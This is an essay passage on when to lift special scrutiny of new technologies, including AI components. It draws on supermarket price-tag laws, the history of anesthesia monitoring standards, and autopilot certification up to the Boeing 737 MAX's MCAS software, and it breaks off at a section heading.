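# When to stop giving a technology special scrutiny, and the risks of stopping too early

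## What special scrutiny is and how it ends

In the early 1970s, American supermarkets began to replace the price sticker on each can with shelf labels and checkout scanners, which read a barcode and look up the price in the store's computer. Several states responded with item-pricing laws, which required stores to keep tagging nearly every item. According to *When Little Things Mean a Lot* (Bergen, Levy and colleagues, 2008), the usual argument for these laws was that the public could not detect pricing mistakes without tags. Michigan's *Pricing and Advertising of Consumer Items* (1976), popularly called the "Scanner Law", was repealed effective September 1, 2011, and few shoppers now think about scanners.

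The compulsory tags were a form of special scrutiny, meaning checks that people apply to a technology because it is new or poorly understood, in addition to those that apply to any product or practice. Normalization happens when people come to treat a technology as ordinary and drop those extra checks, by decision or by habit. Anesthesia, autopilots and credit scores have all gone through some version of it. Organizations now face the same choice with AI components, and the difficulty is knowing when to drop the checks. An AI component is a single AI model or an AI-based function inside a larger system, in a given version, with a given use and given permissions. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports an interview with a practitioner in the energy industry who wanted a human to check everything at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

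When special scrutiny ends, the ordinary rules still apply, including liability for harm, product safety law and professional standards. Checkout scanners show that a technology can become ordinary while its error rate stays well above zero. A store must charge the price it displays, whatever machine adds up the bill, and inspectors still test this. Under the procedure described by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a store fails when more than 2 percent of the prices checked differ from the price charged. A 1998 survey of 1,033 stores by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), NIST and local inspectors found one item in 30 mispriced, down from one in 21 two years earlier, and 71 percent of inspections ended in a pass, up from 45 percent. Warren County's *National Price Verification Report* records a store failure rate of 23 percent in a 2024 survey.

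The ordinary rules may also fit a new technology badly. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to adapt court procedure to the evidence problems AI creates. It dropped the plan in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) finds no successor in sight. Anyone who lifts special checks on an AI component in Europe is therefore relying on liability law that legislators thought needed repair.

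### The layers

Special scrutiny comes in layers, and a legislature or a company can lift one while keeping the others. In premarket review, a regulator examines a product before anyone may sell it, as with new drugs. In a per-use check, a person or a second system examines a single output before it takes effect. The sticker on the can made such a check possible, since a shopper could compare it with the register before paying. Monitoring after release means sampling results in use, as price inspectors do. Incident reporting brings individual failures to someone's attention, and Michigan encouraged it by offering a bounty of up to $5 to anyone who found a pricing error.

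Checking each use of a system works poorly if the person checking defers to the machine, so staff training matters even though it seems to check nothing by itself. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, pairs training with human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains, Article 14 requires a design that lets a person override or stop the system, and Article 26 requires the organization using it to give that job to trained staff. Legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. In a study the paper cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's answer, accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI help.

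Several American jurisdictions were willing to relax one layer of scrutiny for scanners while keeping another, and Bergen and colleagues list some of these arrangements. Schenectady, New York, waived the tags for stores whose pricing errors did not exceed 2.3 percent, and Massachusetts offered a waiver at 98 percent accuracy. Philadelphia could also reimpose the tags. A store with more overcharges than undercharges had to tag its items until it passed four inspections in a row. In all these places officials could give up the expensive per-use check because they kept the cheaper monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends much the same for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long chains of actions. People can relax approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability, while other oversight, such as monitoring and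 review in batches, remains available.

The layer of scrutiny that remains has to work. Massachusetts later let grocers drop the price stickers if they put price-checking scanners in the aisles. In 2014 Consumer World, a consumer advocate's website, tested 140 of these scanners and found that nearly half failed to scan, failed to print a tag or lacked the required signs. Because that figure includes scanners that only lacked signs, it probably overstates how many shoppers had no way to check a price, but it is still a poor result for a device meant to replace the stickers.

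### Four ways scrutiny ends

Special scrutiny ends most clearly through a formal decision. Michigan's repeal, for example, has a date and a text, and people can ask the legislators who voted for it why they did.

By then, though, the law had been losing force for years, because many stores ignored it and officials did not make them all comply. Michigan Public's *Michigan's price tag law headed for repeal* (2011) suggested it might be the most widely ignored law since the 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, and quoted a music store owner who cheerfully admitted that he did not tag individual drumsticks. Enforcement had not stopped altogether, since Wal-Mart had paid a record $1.5 million fine about five years earlier. In Massachusetts, the campaign group PIRG complained in *Consumer Groups Oppose Bill to Remove Prices From Groceries* that aisle scanners at several big chains had gone nine years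 without an inspection. When officials stop enforcing a rule, scrutiny ends much as it would under repeal, except that nobody has to give reasons and the public may still believe it is protected.

A legal definition can also exclude a technology from special scrutiny. The AI Act applies only to what counts as an "AI system", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude a number of older methods. The exclusions cover systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods". Examples include logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns weighted facts about a case into a probability. The Commission writes that one sign a system belongs in this group is that it "has been used in consolidated manner for many years".

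The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that logistic regression stays within the Act when officials use it to decide, for example, who is eligible for public assistance. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. But the objection looks right as policy, however the court interprets the text, because how long people have used a method is weak evidence about what happens to those it wrongly turns down.

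The Commission's test has a counterpart in everyday speech, the "AI effect": once a method works, people stop calling it AI. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in 2004, and two years earlier the roboticist Rodney Brooks had observed that people dismiss a system they understand as "just computation". Chess programs are the standard example, and the guidelines do put the classical kind outside the definition. Yet the European Commission still counts e-mail spam filters as AI, which hardly anyone does in conversation. The AI effect would be a curiosity of language if no checks depended on the name. Where they do, a technology can lose its scrutiny by becoming familiar, without anyone having asked whether it is safe. (Whether AI as a whole is a normal technology is a separate dispute.)

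Scrutiny can also end through habit, without any action by lawmakers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants checked less when the stakes seemed low, when time was short or when they felt confident in the system. Much of this was deliberate and some of it was sensible, but other participants had not noticed at the time that they were checking less. A visible failure could bring the scrutiny back. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a related but more dangerous pattern, the "normalization of deviance", in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because nothing bad has followed.

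### Too early and too late

People can keep scrutiny too long, and item-pricing laws, which require a price tag on each item, give an unusually direct measure of the cost. Bergen and colleagues compared supermarket prices in neighboring parts of three states. New York required tags, New Jersey did not, and Connecticut exempted stores that used electronic shelf labels. Prices were 20 to 25 cents per item higher, or 8.0 to 9.6 percent, in stores that had to use tags. Prices in the exempt stores fell in between, as we would expect if the labor of tagging caused the gap. Other differences between stores in different states could also have contributed, but tags are the most likely explanation.

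In the 1998 survey, supermarkets overcharged on 1.36 percent of items, by 66 cents on average, or less than one cent per item sold. Even if the tags had prevented every overcharge, they would have cost shoppers more than twenty times what they saved.

Elevators are an older case. Builders had a driverless elevator by 1900, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), but people who stepped into one walked straight back out and looked for the operator, and building owners went on paying operators for more than four decades. The turning point came in 1945, when a strike by operators brought New York City to a halt and cost it $100 million in lost taxes.

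The opposite error, ending scrutiny too early, leaves people exposed to failures that a check would have caught. A Guardian investigation of overcharging at American dollar stores gives some idea of the scale. Axios' *Ohio is a hotspot in dollar store overcharging scandal* (2025) reports error rates of 76 percent at one Dollar General and 58 percent at one Family Dollar. ConsumerAffairs' *Do all those low dollar store prices really add up?* reports that, nationally, Dollar General has failed more than 4,300 inspections since January 2022 and Family Dollar 2,100. One store in Utah failed 28 times in a row. Ohio's attorney general won settlements of $1 million and $400,000, but inspectors kept finding double-digit error rates afterwards.

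Neither Ohio nor Utah was among the nine states with item-pricing laws in 2008, so a recent repeal can't explain these figures. But they do cast doubt on the use of an average, because a check that is wasteful across a whole industry can still be badly needed in one part of it. If most of the errors at the worst store were overcharges of the usual size, its customers were losing about 50 cents an item, and price tags there would have been well worth their cost. These chains also do much of their business in poor neighborhoods and rural towns with few other shops.

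Ending scrutiny too early is harder to notice than ending it too late, mainly because removing a check often removes the means of finding out that it was still needed. PIRG pointed out that without a price sticker on the item, a shopper has nothing to compare the receipt with. Stores can also show their losses more easily than shoppers can. A study for New York's grocers put the cost of tagging at $154,000 per store, a figure any store owner can take to a legislator, while an overcharged customer loses small change and usually never knows. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this pattern as typical of innovation, where the benefits are concrete, immediate and private and the harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. The asymmetry is only partial, because New York shoppers also did not know that tags were adding 20 cents to an item, and item-pricing laws had existed for almost 30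 years before any academic study measured their cost.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why the timing is difficult. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes a short version of his argument: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Early on, a government can impose rules without much resistance because few people depend on the technology, but nobody has yet seen what it does at scale. By the time its effects are visible, firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

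The dilemma also applies to ending regulation, though writers usually apply it to the start. As a technology is used, the evidence that would justify lifting a check builds up, but so does dependence on the technology. A supermarket chain that has laid off its stickering staff will fight any law that would make it rehire them. Lifting a check is therefore easier than restoring it, and a decision that looks reversible on paper may not be reversible in practice.

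Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the remedies. He wanted decision-makers to keep alternatives open, to prefer options whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to go on monitoring technologies after they have become entrenched. In his view, scrutiny should last as long as debate can continue. This is a much more persuasive argument for monitoring than for keeping every check. Keeping every check would repeat the mistake of the price tags, since sampling a few hundred prices costs far less than tagging all of them.

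Since 1980, controlling new technologies has proved easier than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant, so regulators know early what to look for. Nuclear power, which Collingridge took as the clearest case of his dilemma, has a better safety record than its critics of the 1970s expected. The article credits layers of redundant safeguards and the small number of technically competent organizations that run the plants. It finds control harder where the causal mechanism is new, where the risk depends on how people respond, and where a technology's capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". A general-purpose agent fits that last description, while a model that reads one kind of medical scan does not obviously fit it.

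### Two kinds of drift

A decision to end scrutiny is based on how a component performed when reviewers examined it, but that performance can change. Performance drift is a change over time in how often a component is right while its task stays the same. For example, inspectors found that many dollar stores had too few workers to replace old shelf tags. In such a store, the price charged at checkout will match the displayed price less and less often, even though neither the scanner nor its task has changed.

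Capability drift is a change, after review, in what a component can do or is allowed to do. Electronic shelf labels, small screens that let a retailer change prices remotely, are a disputed example. Connecticut exempted stores that used them from having to put a price on each item because the shelf and register prices would always match, and the labels still do well on that test. But remote control also lets a retailer reprice a whole store as often as it likes. Fortune's *Digital shelf labels are supposed to save shoppers money* (2026) reports that a number of Norwegian grocery chains began rapid daily repricing after installing the screens. New Jersey's governor signed a law in July 2026 that freezes new electronic labels for a year while the state studies them. Grocers say the labels are tools for efficiency, and Walmart showed a reporter that its store staff can use them to lower prices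 but not raise them. A union official replied that retailers are "laying the groundwork" for prices that move with demand. Walmart's limit applies to store staff, and the company could lift it.

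## Anesthesia, where routine use came with more monitoring

Price scanners lost their special checks as shoppers got used to them, but anesthesia was monitored more closely after it became routine. Doctors took it up within months, with hardly any checks, and American anesthesiologists adopted strict monitoring rules only in the 1980s, after well over a century of routine use.

### Routine before anyone had counted the deaths

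Before anesthesia, surgery was quick, brutal and rare. Surgeons at the Royal Infirmary in Edinburgh performed about 35 operations a year in the early 1830s, according to Griffiths's *The Chloroform Controversies* (1969). William Morton, a Boston dentist, introduced ether in 1846, and by March 1847 the Paris hospitals had used it often enough for a doctor to compare their death rates with earlier ones. *On the Progress of Etherization* describes that comparison and a French table of 211 operations, both of which favored ether. But these figures covered surgical deaths from every cause, so they could not show how often the anesthetic itself killed patients, and 211 operations were far too few to measure that rate.

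In November 1847 the Edinburgh doctor James Young Simpson began using chloroform, which smelled better than ether and needed no equipment beyond a handkerchief. It soon almost replaced ether across Europe. On January 28, 1848, 15-year-old Hannah Greener inhaled about a teaspoonful from a cloth so that a surgeon could remove her toenail. She died within two minutes.

John Snow, the London doctor now better known for his work on cholera, explained what had gone wrong. In *On the fatal cases of inhalation of chloroform* (1849), he calculated that 12 breaths of air saturated with chloroform had the same effect as 32 with ether. He estimated that a patient's blood held about 18 minims of chloroform during surgery (a minim is roughly a drop) and that a little over 30 would stop the breathing. After the cloth came off, the patient could absorb another 12 from the vapor already in the lungs. Snow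 wrote that ether's safety record "could be no guarantee" for chloroform. His remedy was an inhaler that diluted the vapor with air, and he had recommended dilution early in January 1848, before anyone had died from chloroform.

Doctors soon had lists of chloroform deaths, but they did not know how many patients had inhaled the drug safely. One list, in *Anesthesia* (1852), has 23 cases, including eight patients who were being treated for a toenail or a tooth. In 1859 an English doctor, John Chapman, estimated one death in 16,000 by dividing a guess of 1.2 million chloroform anesthetics by the 74 deaths he could find in print. The Chicago surgeon E. Andrews thought this estimate worthless, because a surgeon who has killed a patient "does not feel in a mood for publishing it".

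Andrews spent three years compiling a better count of deaths under anesthesia for *The Relative Dangers of Anæsthesia by Chloroform and Ether* (1870). He used hospital records or staff estimates, and only where he could get both the number of anesthetics given and the number of deaths. Chloroform killed 43 of 117,078 patients, or one in 2,723. Ether killed four of 92,815, or one in 23,204. With only four ether deaths, the exact ratio is uncertain, but chloroform was clearly the more dangerous drug, and surgeons had been using it for more than twenty years by then.

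### The chloroform inquiries

Meanwhile, committees had been trying to work out how chloroform killed. By 1864 reported deaths had reached 124, and a committee of the Royal Medical and Chirurgical Society in London concluded that a mixture of 2 to 4 percent chloroform in air was safe and that higher concentrations were more dangerous. Griffiths credits the report with ending the use of chloroform in England. That must be an overstatement, since doctors were still arguing about London's chloroform deaths in 1889. A Glasgow committee then found chloroform more dangerous than ether and listed "sudden stoppage of the heart" among the chief dangers, as quoted in *A Note Concerning the Action of Chloroform*. According to Griffiths, this finding changed little, though it delighted the English and angered Edinburgh.

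The quarrel mattered because it determined what the person giving the drug should watch. Simpson's followers in Edinburgh taught that breathing always failed before the heart, so it was enough to watch breathing. Edward Lawrie, who ran the medical school at Hyderabad in India, went further. *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform* (1889) reports experiments on 141 dogs in support of his view, along with his experience of supervising 40,000 to 50,000 administrations. His students were "never allowed" to feel the pulse while giving chloroform, because he believed the drug never affected the heart until after breathing had stopped.

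The London journal *The Lancet* was skeptical and sent a pharmacologist, Lauder Brunton, to repeat the work. The second commission recorded about 150 animal experiments on blood pressure and the heart, and agreed with Lawrie. In *Hyderabad Chloroform Commission* (1890), it told doctors to go "entirely by the respiration" and promised "absolute safety" to anyone who obeyed its rules. It was proposing to drop a check made at each use, based on a good record and these experiments.

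Patients went on dying. In *Administration of Anæsthetics* (1895), Richardson counted 48 recorded deaths in a year, 42 of them from pure chloroform. In 37 of the 48, the patient died before the operation began, which a slow overdose could not easily explain. An answer came in 1911, when the researcher Levy gave adrenaline to cats under chloroform and many died suddenly of ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. Levy concluded that fright or pain could trigger fibrillation in a lightly anesthetized patient.

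If Levy was right, the Hyderabad experiments on dogs correctly showed what happens in an overdose but missed another kind of death, in which the pulse fails first. Griffiths points out that Levy never tested the everyday triggers he proposed, and thinks Edinburgh was right about chloroform when skilled practitioners gave it. But even on that view, a rule against feeling the pulse gave up a warning for very little benefit.

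### A death rate and an insurance bill

*A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954), by the American researchers Beecher and Todd, was a much larger count. It covered 599,548 anesthetics given at ten university hospitals from 1948 to 1952. Beecher and Todd reviewed all 7,977 deaths and assigned each a primary cause. Anesthesia had killed one patient in 1,560, or about 384 people, which was about one in twenty of the deaths. They noted that in 1952 anesthesia had killed 2.4 times as many people as polio, and called it a major public health problem.

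Comparing Beecher and Todd's figure of one death in 1,560 with Andrews's lower death rate for chloroform is unfair to the later doctors. Andrews generally relied on hospital staff to say which deaths the anesthetic had caused, and left out many vaguely reported ones, while Beecher and Todd reviewed every death. Surgeons were also attempting much longer operations by 1950. Still, anesthesia was not safe even after a century of routine use.

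The cost of lawsuits finally brought strict rules. In the early 1980s anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 percent of malpractice payouts, as Eichhorn (2020) recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. The hospitals' insurer, which the Harvard medical community owned, pressed for an explanation. A committee under John Eichhorn, a Harvard anesthesiologist, reviewed past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of the accidents. This was consistent with an earlier study, *Preventable anesthesia mishaps*, which found that 82 percent of preventable incidents involved human error and that the most frequent incident was a breathing hose coming loose.

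Harvard adopted the committee's rules in 1985, and Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues published them in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). An anesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout. Staff had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, each by at least one listed method. They also had to continuously display the heart's electrical activity and measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The rules required an oxygen analyzer on every machine, an alarm for a disconnected hose whenever a patient was on a ventilator, and a way to take the patient's temperature.

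The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted a national version of the Harvard rules in October 1986. Its first rule required qualified staff to be in the room for the whole procedure. Eichhorn recalls that into the 1980s some practitioners would leave a patient on a ventilator while they took a break. Others did a crossword, looking up every five minutes or so to write down the vital signs. Anesthesia had become familiar enough for attention to lapse, though most anesthesiologists were already doing much of what the new rules required.

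The ASA was more cautious about new devices. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Both were just becoming widely available, so in 1986 the ASA only "encouraged" their use. It made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and capnography later. Using the word "standards" gave the compulsory parts legal force, because an anesthesiologist who willfully ignored them and injured a patient could expect to lose in court.

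### Eleven accidents

In *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (1989), Eichhorn used Harvard's own accidents to test the rules. He reviewed about a million anesthetics given from 1976 to 1988 to patients who were healthy or had only mild disease. According to Islam and Auerbach's summary in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, he found 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia. He judged eight of them preventable because they involved failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen, which the required monitors can detect. Ten of the 11 accidents happened before the standards took effect in mid-1985, and one happened afterwards.

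That looks like a large improvement, but Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation shows why. The standards were in force for about a quarter of the period. Suppose that they made no difference and that the hospitals gave anesthetics at a steady pace. Each accident then had a one-in-four chance of falling after the change, so two or three of the 11 should have done so. The probability of seeing one or none is

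0.75¹¹ + 11 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.042 + 0.155 ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. Chance could easily have produced the fall. Even if there had been no accidents at all after 1985, the probability would have been 4 percent, only just under the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. (How much trouble-free use it takes to say something about rare events is a general problem.) A run of expensive claims had also prompted the standards in the first place, and a bad run tends to be followed by a better one whatever anybody does.

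A real threefold fall in accidents would also fit these data well, so none of this counts against the monitors. The details of each accident are more informative than the before-and-after count. The accidents that Eichhorn thought monitoring would have prevented made up 88 percent of the insurance payout, and most had a simple physical cause. He was not a neutral judge, because he had chaired the committee that wrote the rules, and hindsight makes it easy to believe that someone would have heeded an alarm. But a loose hose or an interrupted oxygen supply is less open to interpretation than most medical errors.

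### The fall in deaths and the missing proof

Anesthesia has become much safer since Beecher and Todd. *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), put the American death rate at between one in 4,000 and one in 10,000, when doctors gave some 20 million anesthetics a year. Pandya, Majid and Desai, in *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards* (2021), estimate a rate of one in 400,000 for healthy patients today, perhaps a tenth of the rate in the early 1980s. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* gives a smaller fall, from one in 2,500 to one in 13,000 over 50 years. Estimates limited to healthy patients will always be lower, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which patients are counted.

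Monitoring standards can't explain the whole decline in deaths. If the APSF's range is right for the years around 1986, the death rate had dropped to between a sixth and two-fifths of Beecher and Todd's figure before the standards could have had much effect. Anesthesiologists also got better training and safer drugs over the same decades, and some of them gave these as much credit as they gave the monitors.

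A randomized trial can separate the causes, and Danish researchers ran one on the pulse oximeter with 20,802 surgical patients. They assigned each patient to have an oximeter or not, during the operation and in the recovery room. Staff with an oximeter diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often, and they responded by giving more oxygen. Signs that the heart was short of blood appeared in 12 monitored patients and 26 unmonitored ones. Yet 10 percent of the monitored patients had complications afterwards, against 9.4 percent of the others, and equal numbers died in the hospital. Even so, 80 percent of the doctors said they felt more secure with the device, and 18 percent said it had helped them avoid a serious event.

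In *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (2014), Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues later reviewed all five randomized trials. Nine-tenths of the 22,992 patients came from the Danish trial. The reviewers found no evidence that oximetry changes patients' outcomes, and called its value questionable.

This result is very weak evidence about deaths. At the APSF's rates, anesthesia would have killed between two and five of the 20,802 Danish patients across both groups. Even if the oximeter had prevented every such death in its group, the difference would have been undetectable among the many deaths from illness. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* makes the same point about all the trials. The finding on complications is harder to dismiss, because Pedersen and colleagues thought the studies were large enough to show a reduction there. But the patients without an oximeter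 still had skilled staff caring for them in well-run hospitals, so the trial measured what one more device adds to good care, not whether anyone needs to watch the patient.

Eichhorn replies that nobody will ever run a trial of that broader question, because it would need a group of unmonitored patients, and asking anyone to join it would be unethical. He offers insurance prices as evidence instead. Premiums for Harvard's anesthesiologists fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991, presumably because insurers expected to pay less in claims. His defenders can also cite *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), for which anesthesiologists reviewed 1,175 closed malpractice claims and asked whether additional monitors would have prevented the harm. Islam and Auerbach report its conclusion that oximetry and capnography together "could be expected" to help.

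The premiums are good evidence that claims fell, and probably that accidents did, but poor evidence of why, since better drugs and training would have cut premiums just as well. The claims review is weakened by hindsight, as Eichhorn's own is. That leaves the physical argument that a monitor can alert staff when a patient under anesthesia, who cannot speak up, stops getting oxygen. Monitors are also cheap to run once a hospital has bought them, so they need not prevent many deaths to be worth having. But they take up staff attention. In a study of intensive care units that Islam and Auerbach cite, an alarm went off every 37 minutes, and 72 percent of the alarms led to no change in treatment.

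### What became ordinary

The ASA would probably write such rules differently today. It now prefers "practice parameters", which follow an exhaustive literature search and a formal statistical review, and Eichhorn thinks new detailed standards are highly unlikely. The 1986 rules might have had difficulty passing that process, since Islam and Auerbach found that only "speculative evidence" supported them when they were introduced. Islam and Auerbach also found that few clinicians doubt the rules' merit.

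Anesthesia has long been routine. Hospitals no longer question whether it works, and few patients hesitate over it as a novelty. Yet the duty to watch each patient has grown, because a long record of safe anesthetics can't show whether a particular patient's hose has just come loose. Some practitioners did let their attention slip, and the profession responded by making the duty explicit. Since then the ASA has extended continuous capnography to moderate and deep sedation, and its standards still require someone qualified to stay in the room.

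## Autopilot and the growth of cockpit automation

Doctors used anesthesia for decades before anyone counted the deaths properly. Aviation at first adopted the autopilot just as casually, but by the 1960s regulators were setting a maximum accident rate before approving new automatic equipment. That approach has worked very well overall. It failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers and regulators gave one piece of software much less attention than it needed.

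### From level flight to automatic landing

On June 18, 1914, the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat along the Seine near Paris with both hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out onto a wing. Gyroscopes sensed the tilt and moved the controls to level the aircraft. Sperry won a French safety competition with the device. In 1933 Wiley Post used a Sperry autopilot to fly around the world alone, and airliners began to carry similar devices that decade. They handled the routine work of holding course and altitude, and a pilot who noticed a fault in cruise had time to switch the autopilot off and fly by hand.

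Landing was different, because a fault a few feet above the runway leaves a pilot almost no time to take over. The British government had set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 to deal with fog, and in June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers aboard. The Air Registration Board, then the British regulator, set a target for such systems of no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, which was roughly ten times better than pilots were managing by hand.

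Nobody could prove such a rate with test landings, so engineers calculated it from the failure rates of the parts. The Trident had three automatic channels, and if one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it. Suppose that each channel fails once in 10,000 landings, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail on the same landing is then about

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

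which is inside the target. But a design error shared by all three channels would make the sum worthless, since they would then fail together.

Automatic landing is now ordinary, but regulators must still approve the aircraft, the runway equipment and the crew's training before an airline can use it in dense fog. Airlines have meanwhile dropped the radio operator, then the navigator and finally the flight engineer. A US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without an engineer.

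The safety record suggests these were good decisions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

### How severity sets the depth of review

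Regulators can't examine every part of an airliner with equal care, so they concentrate on the failures that would do most harm. The manufacturer lists the ways in which each function can fail, predicts the effect on the aircraft and its crew, and puts each failure in one of four classes. As the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains, the class then drives the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American air accidents.)

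| Class | Effect of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduces control or backup, or adds to the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduces safety margins and may kill a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kills many people, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

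The FAA requires no numerical analysis for minor failures, but its guidance rules out any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

All of this depends on classifying the failure correctly. A manufacturer that rates a failure too low weakens several protections at once, because the failure is then held to a looser limit, requires fewer backups and gets less attention from the regulator. The rating also depends on predicting how pilots will react, since a failure may be only major if they correct it within a few seconds but catastrophic if they don't.

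### MCAS and the name it went by

In 2011 Boeing responded to a new Airbus by putting larger engines on its 737. The engines had to sit higher and farther forward, and in some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. On each flight, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

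A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor gave a reading that was far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how MCAS got through certification. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it but drew heavily on Boeing's records. In June 2013 a Boeing employee summarized a meeting about how to describe the software and warned that emphasizing its novelty might mean "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to call it MCAS inside the company and present it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older 737 function that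 also moves the stabilizer. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

The description was technically correct, and Boeing points out that it told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and sometimes called it new. But the label mattered because, under the "changed product rule" for modified aircraft, a manufacturer has to show compliance again only for the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. Some of the 737's design rules still dated from 1967. The FAA uses issue papers to settle difficult or unusual points, and the 737 MAX had 88 of them, none specifically about MCAS.

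The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded an issue paper if its engineers had fully understood the MCAS software. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots move by pulling on the column. The panel was judging in hindsight, but it reached this view because MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the controls felt, a use that no existing rule was written to address.

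Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid the word "new". It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. A month before the memo, its chief project engineer had listed MCAS as a risk to that goal.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure takes both figures from Boeing's internal specifications.

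The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the stabilizer's speed as 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement of 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds. That matches the nine- and ten-second movements the NTSB found on the flight recorders. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. Under the old limit, a single activation would have ended after about two seconds, at 0.6 degrees, however slowly the pilot responded. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond under the new limit would face the full 2.5 degrees.

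MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot had used the trim switches to correct it. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. An earlier MCAS that Boeing had built for a military tanker used at least two sensors and made only one movement per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

The 2016 change was a clear case of capability drift, and people disagree about whether Boeing reassessed the risk. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator and left the hazard class unchanged, so Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* overstates the failure when it says the company did not re-run its safety assessments. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or the preliminary safety assessment, to describe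 what MCAS could now do at low speed, so an FAA engineer who relied on those documents would still have been reading about the weaker version.

Some people at the FAA knew about the expanded MCAS. Boeing says FAA staff watched it during test flights. Courthouse News reports that an inspector general found that those involved in flight tests knew of the change, while certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not.

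On March 30, 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, a Boeing technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave the system out of the flight manual. An FAA official who had not heard about the redesign agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing, including 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. It at first kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated those too in the last months before approval. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification organization had about 1,500. Delegation is common in aviation, and some was unavoidable with those numbers, but the FAA's delegated work included the parts where an outsider was most likely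 to question Boeing's assumptions.

### Four seconds

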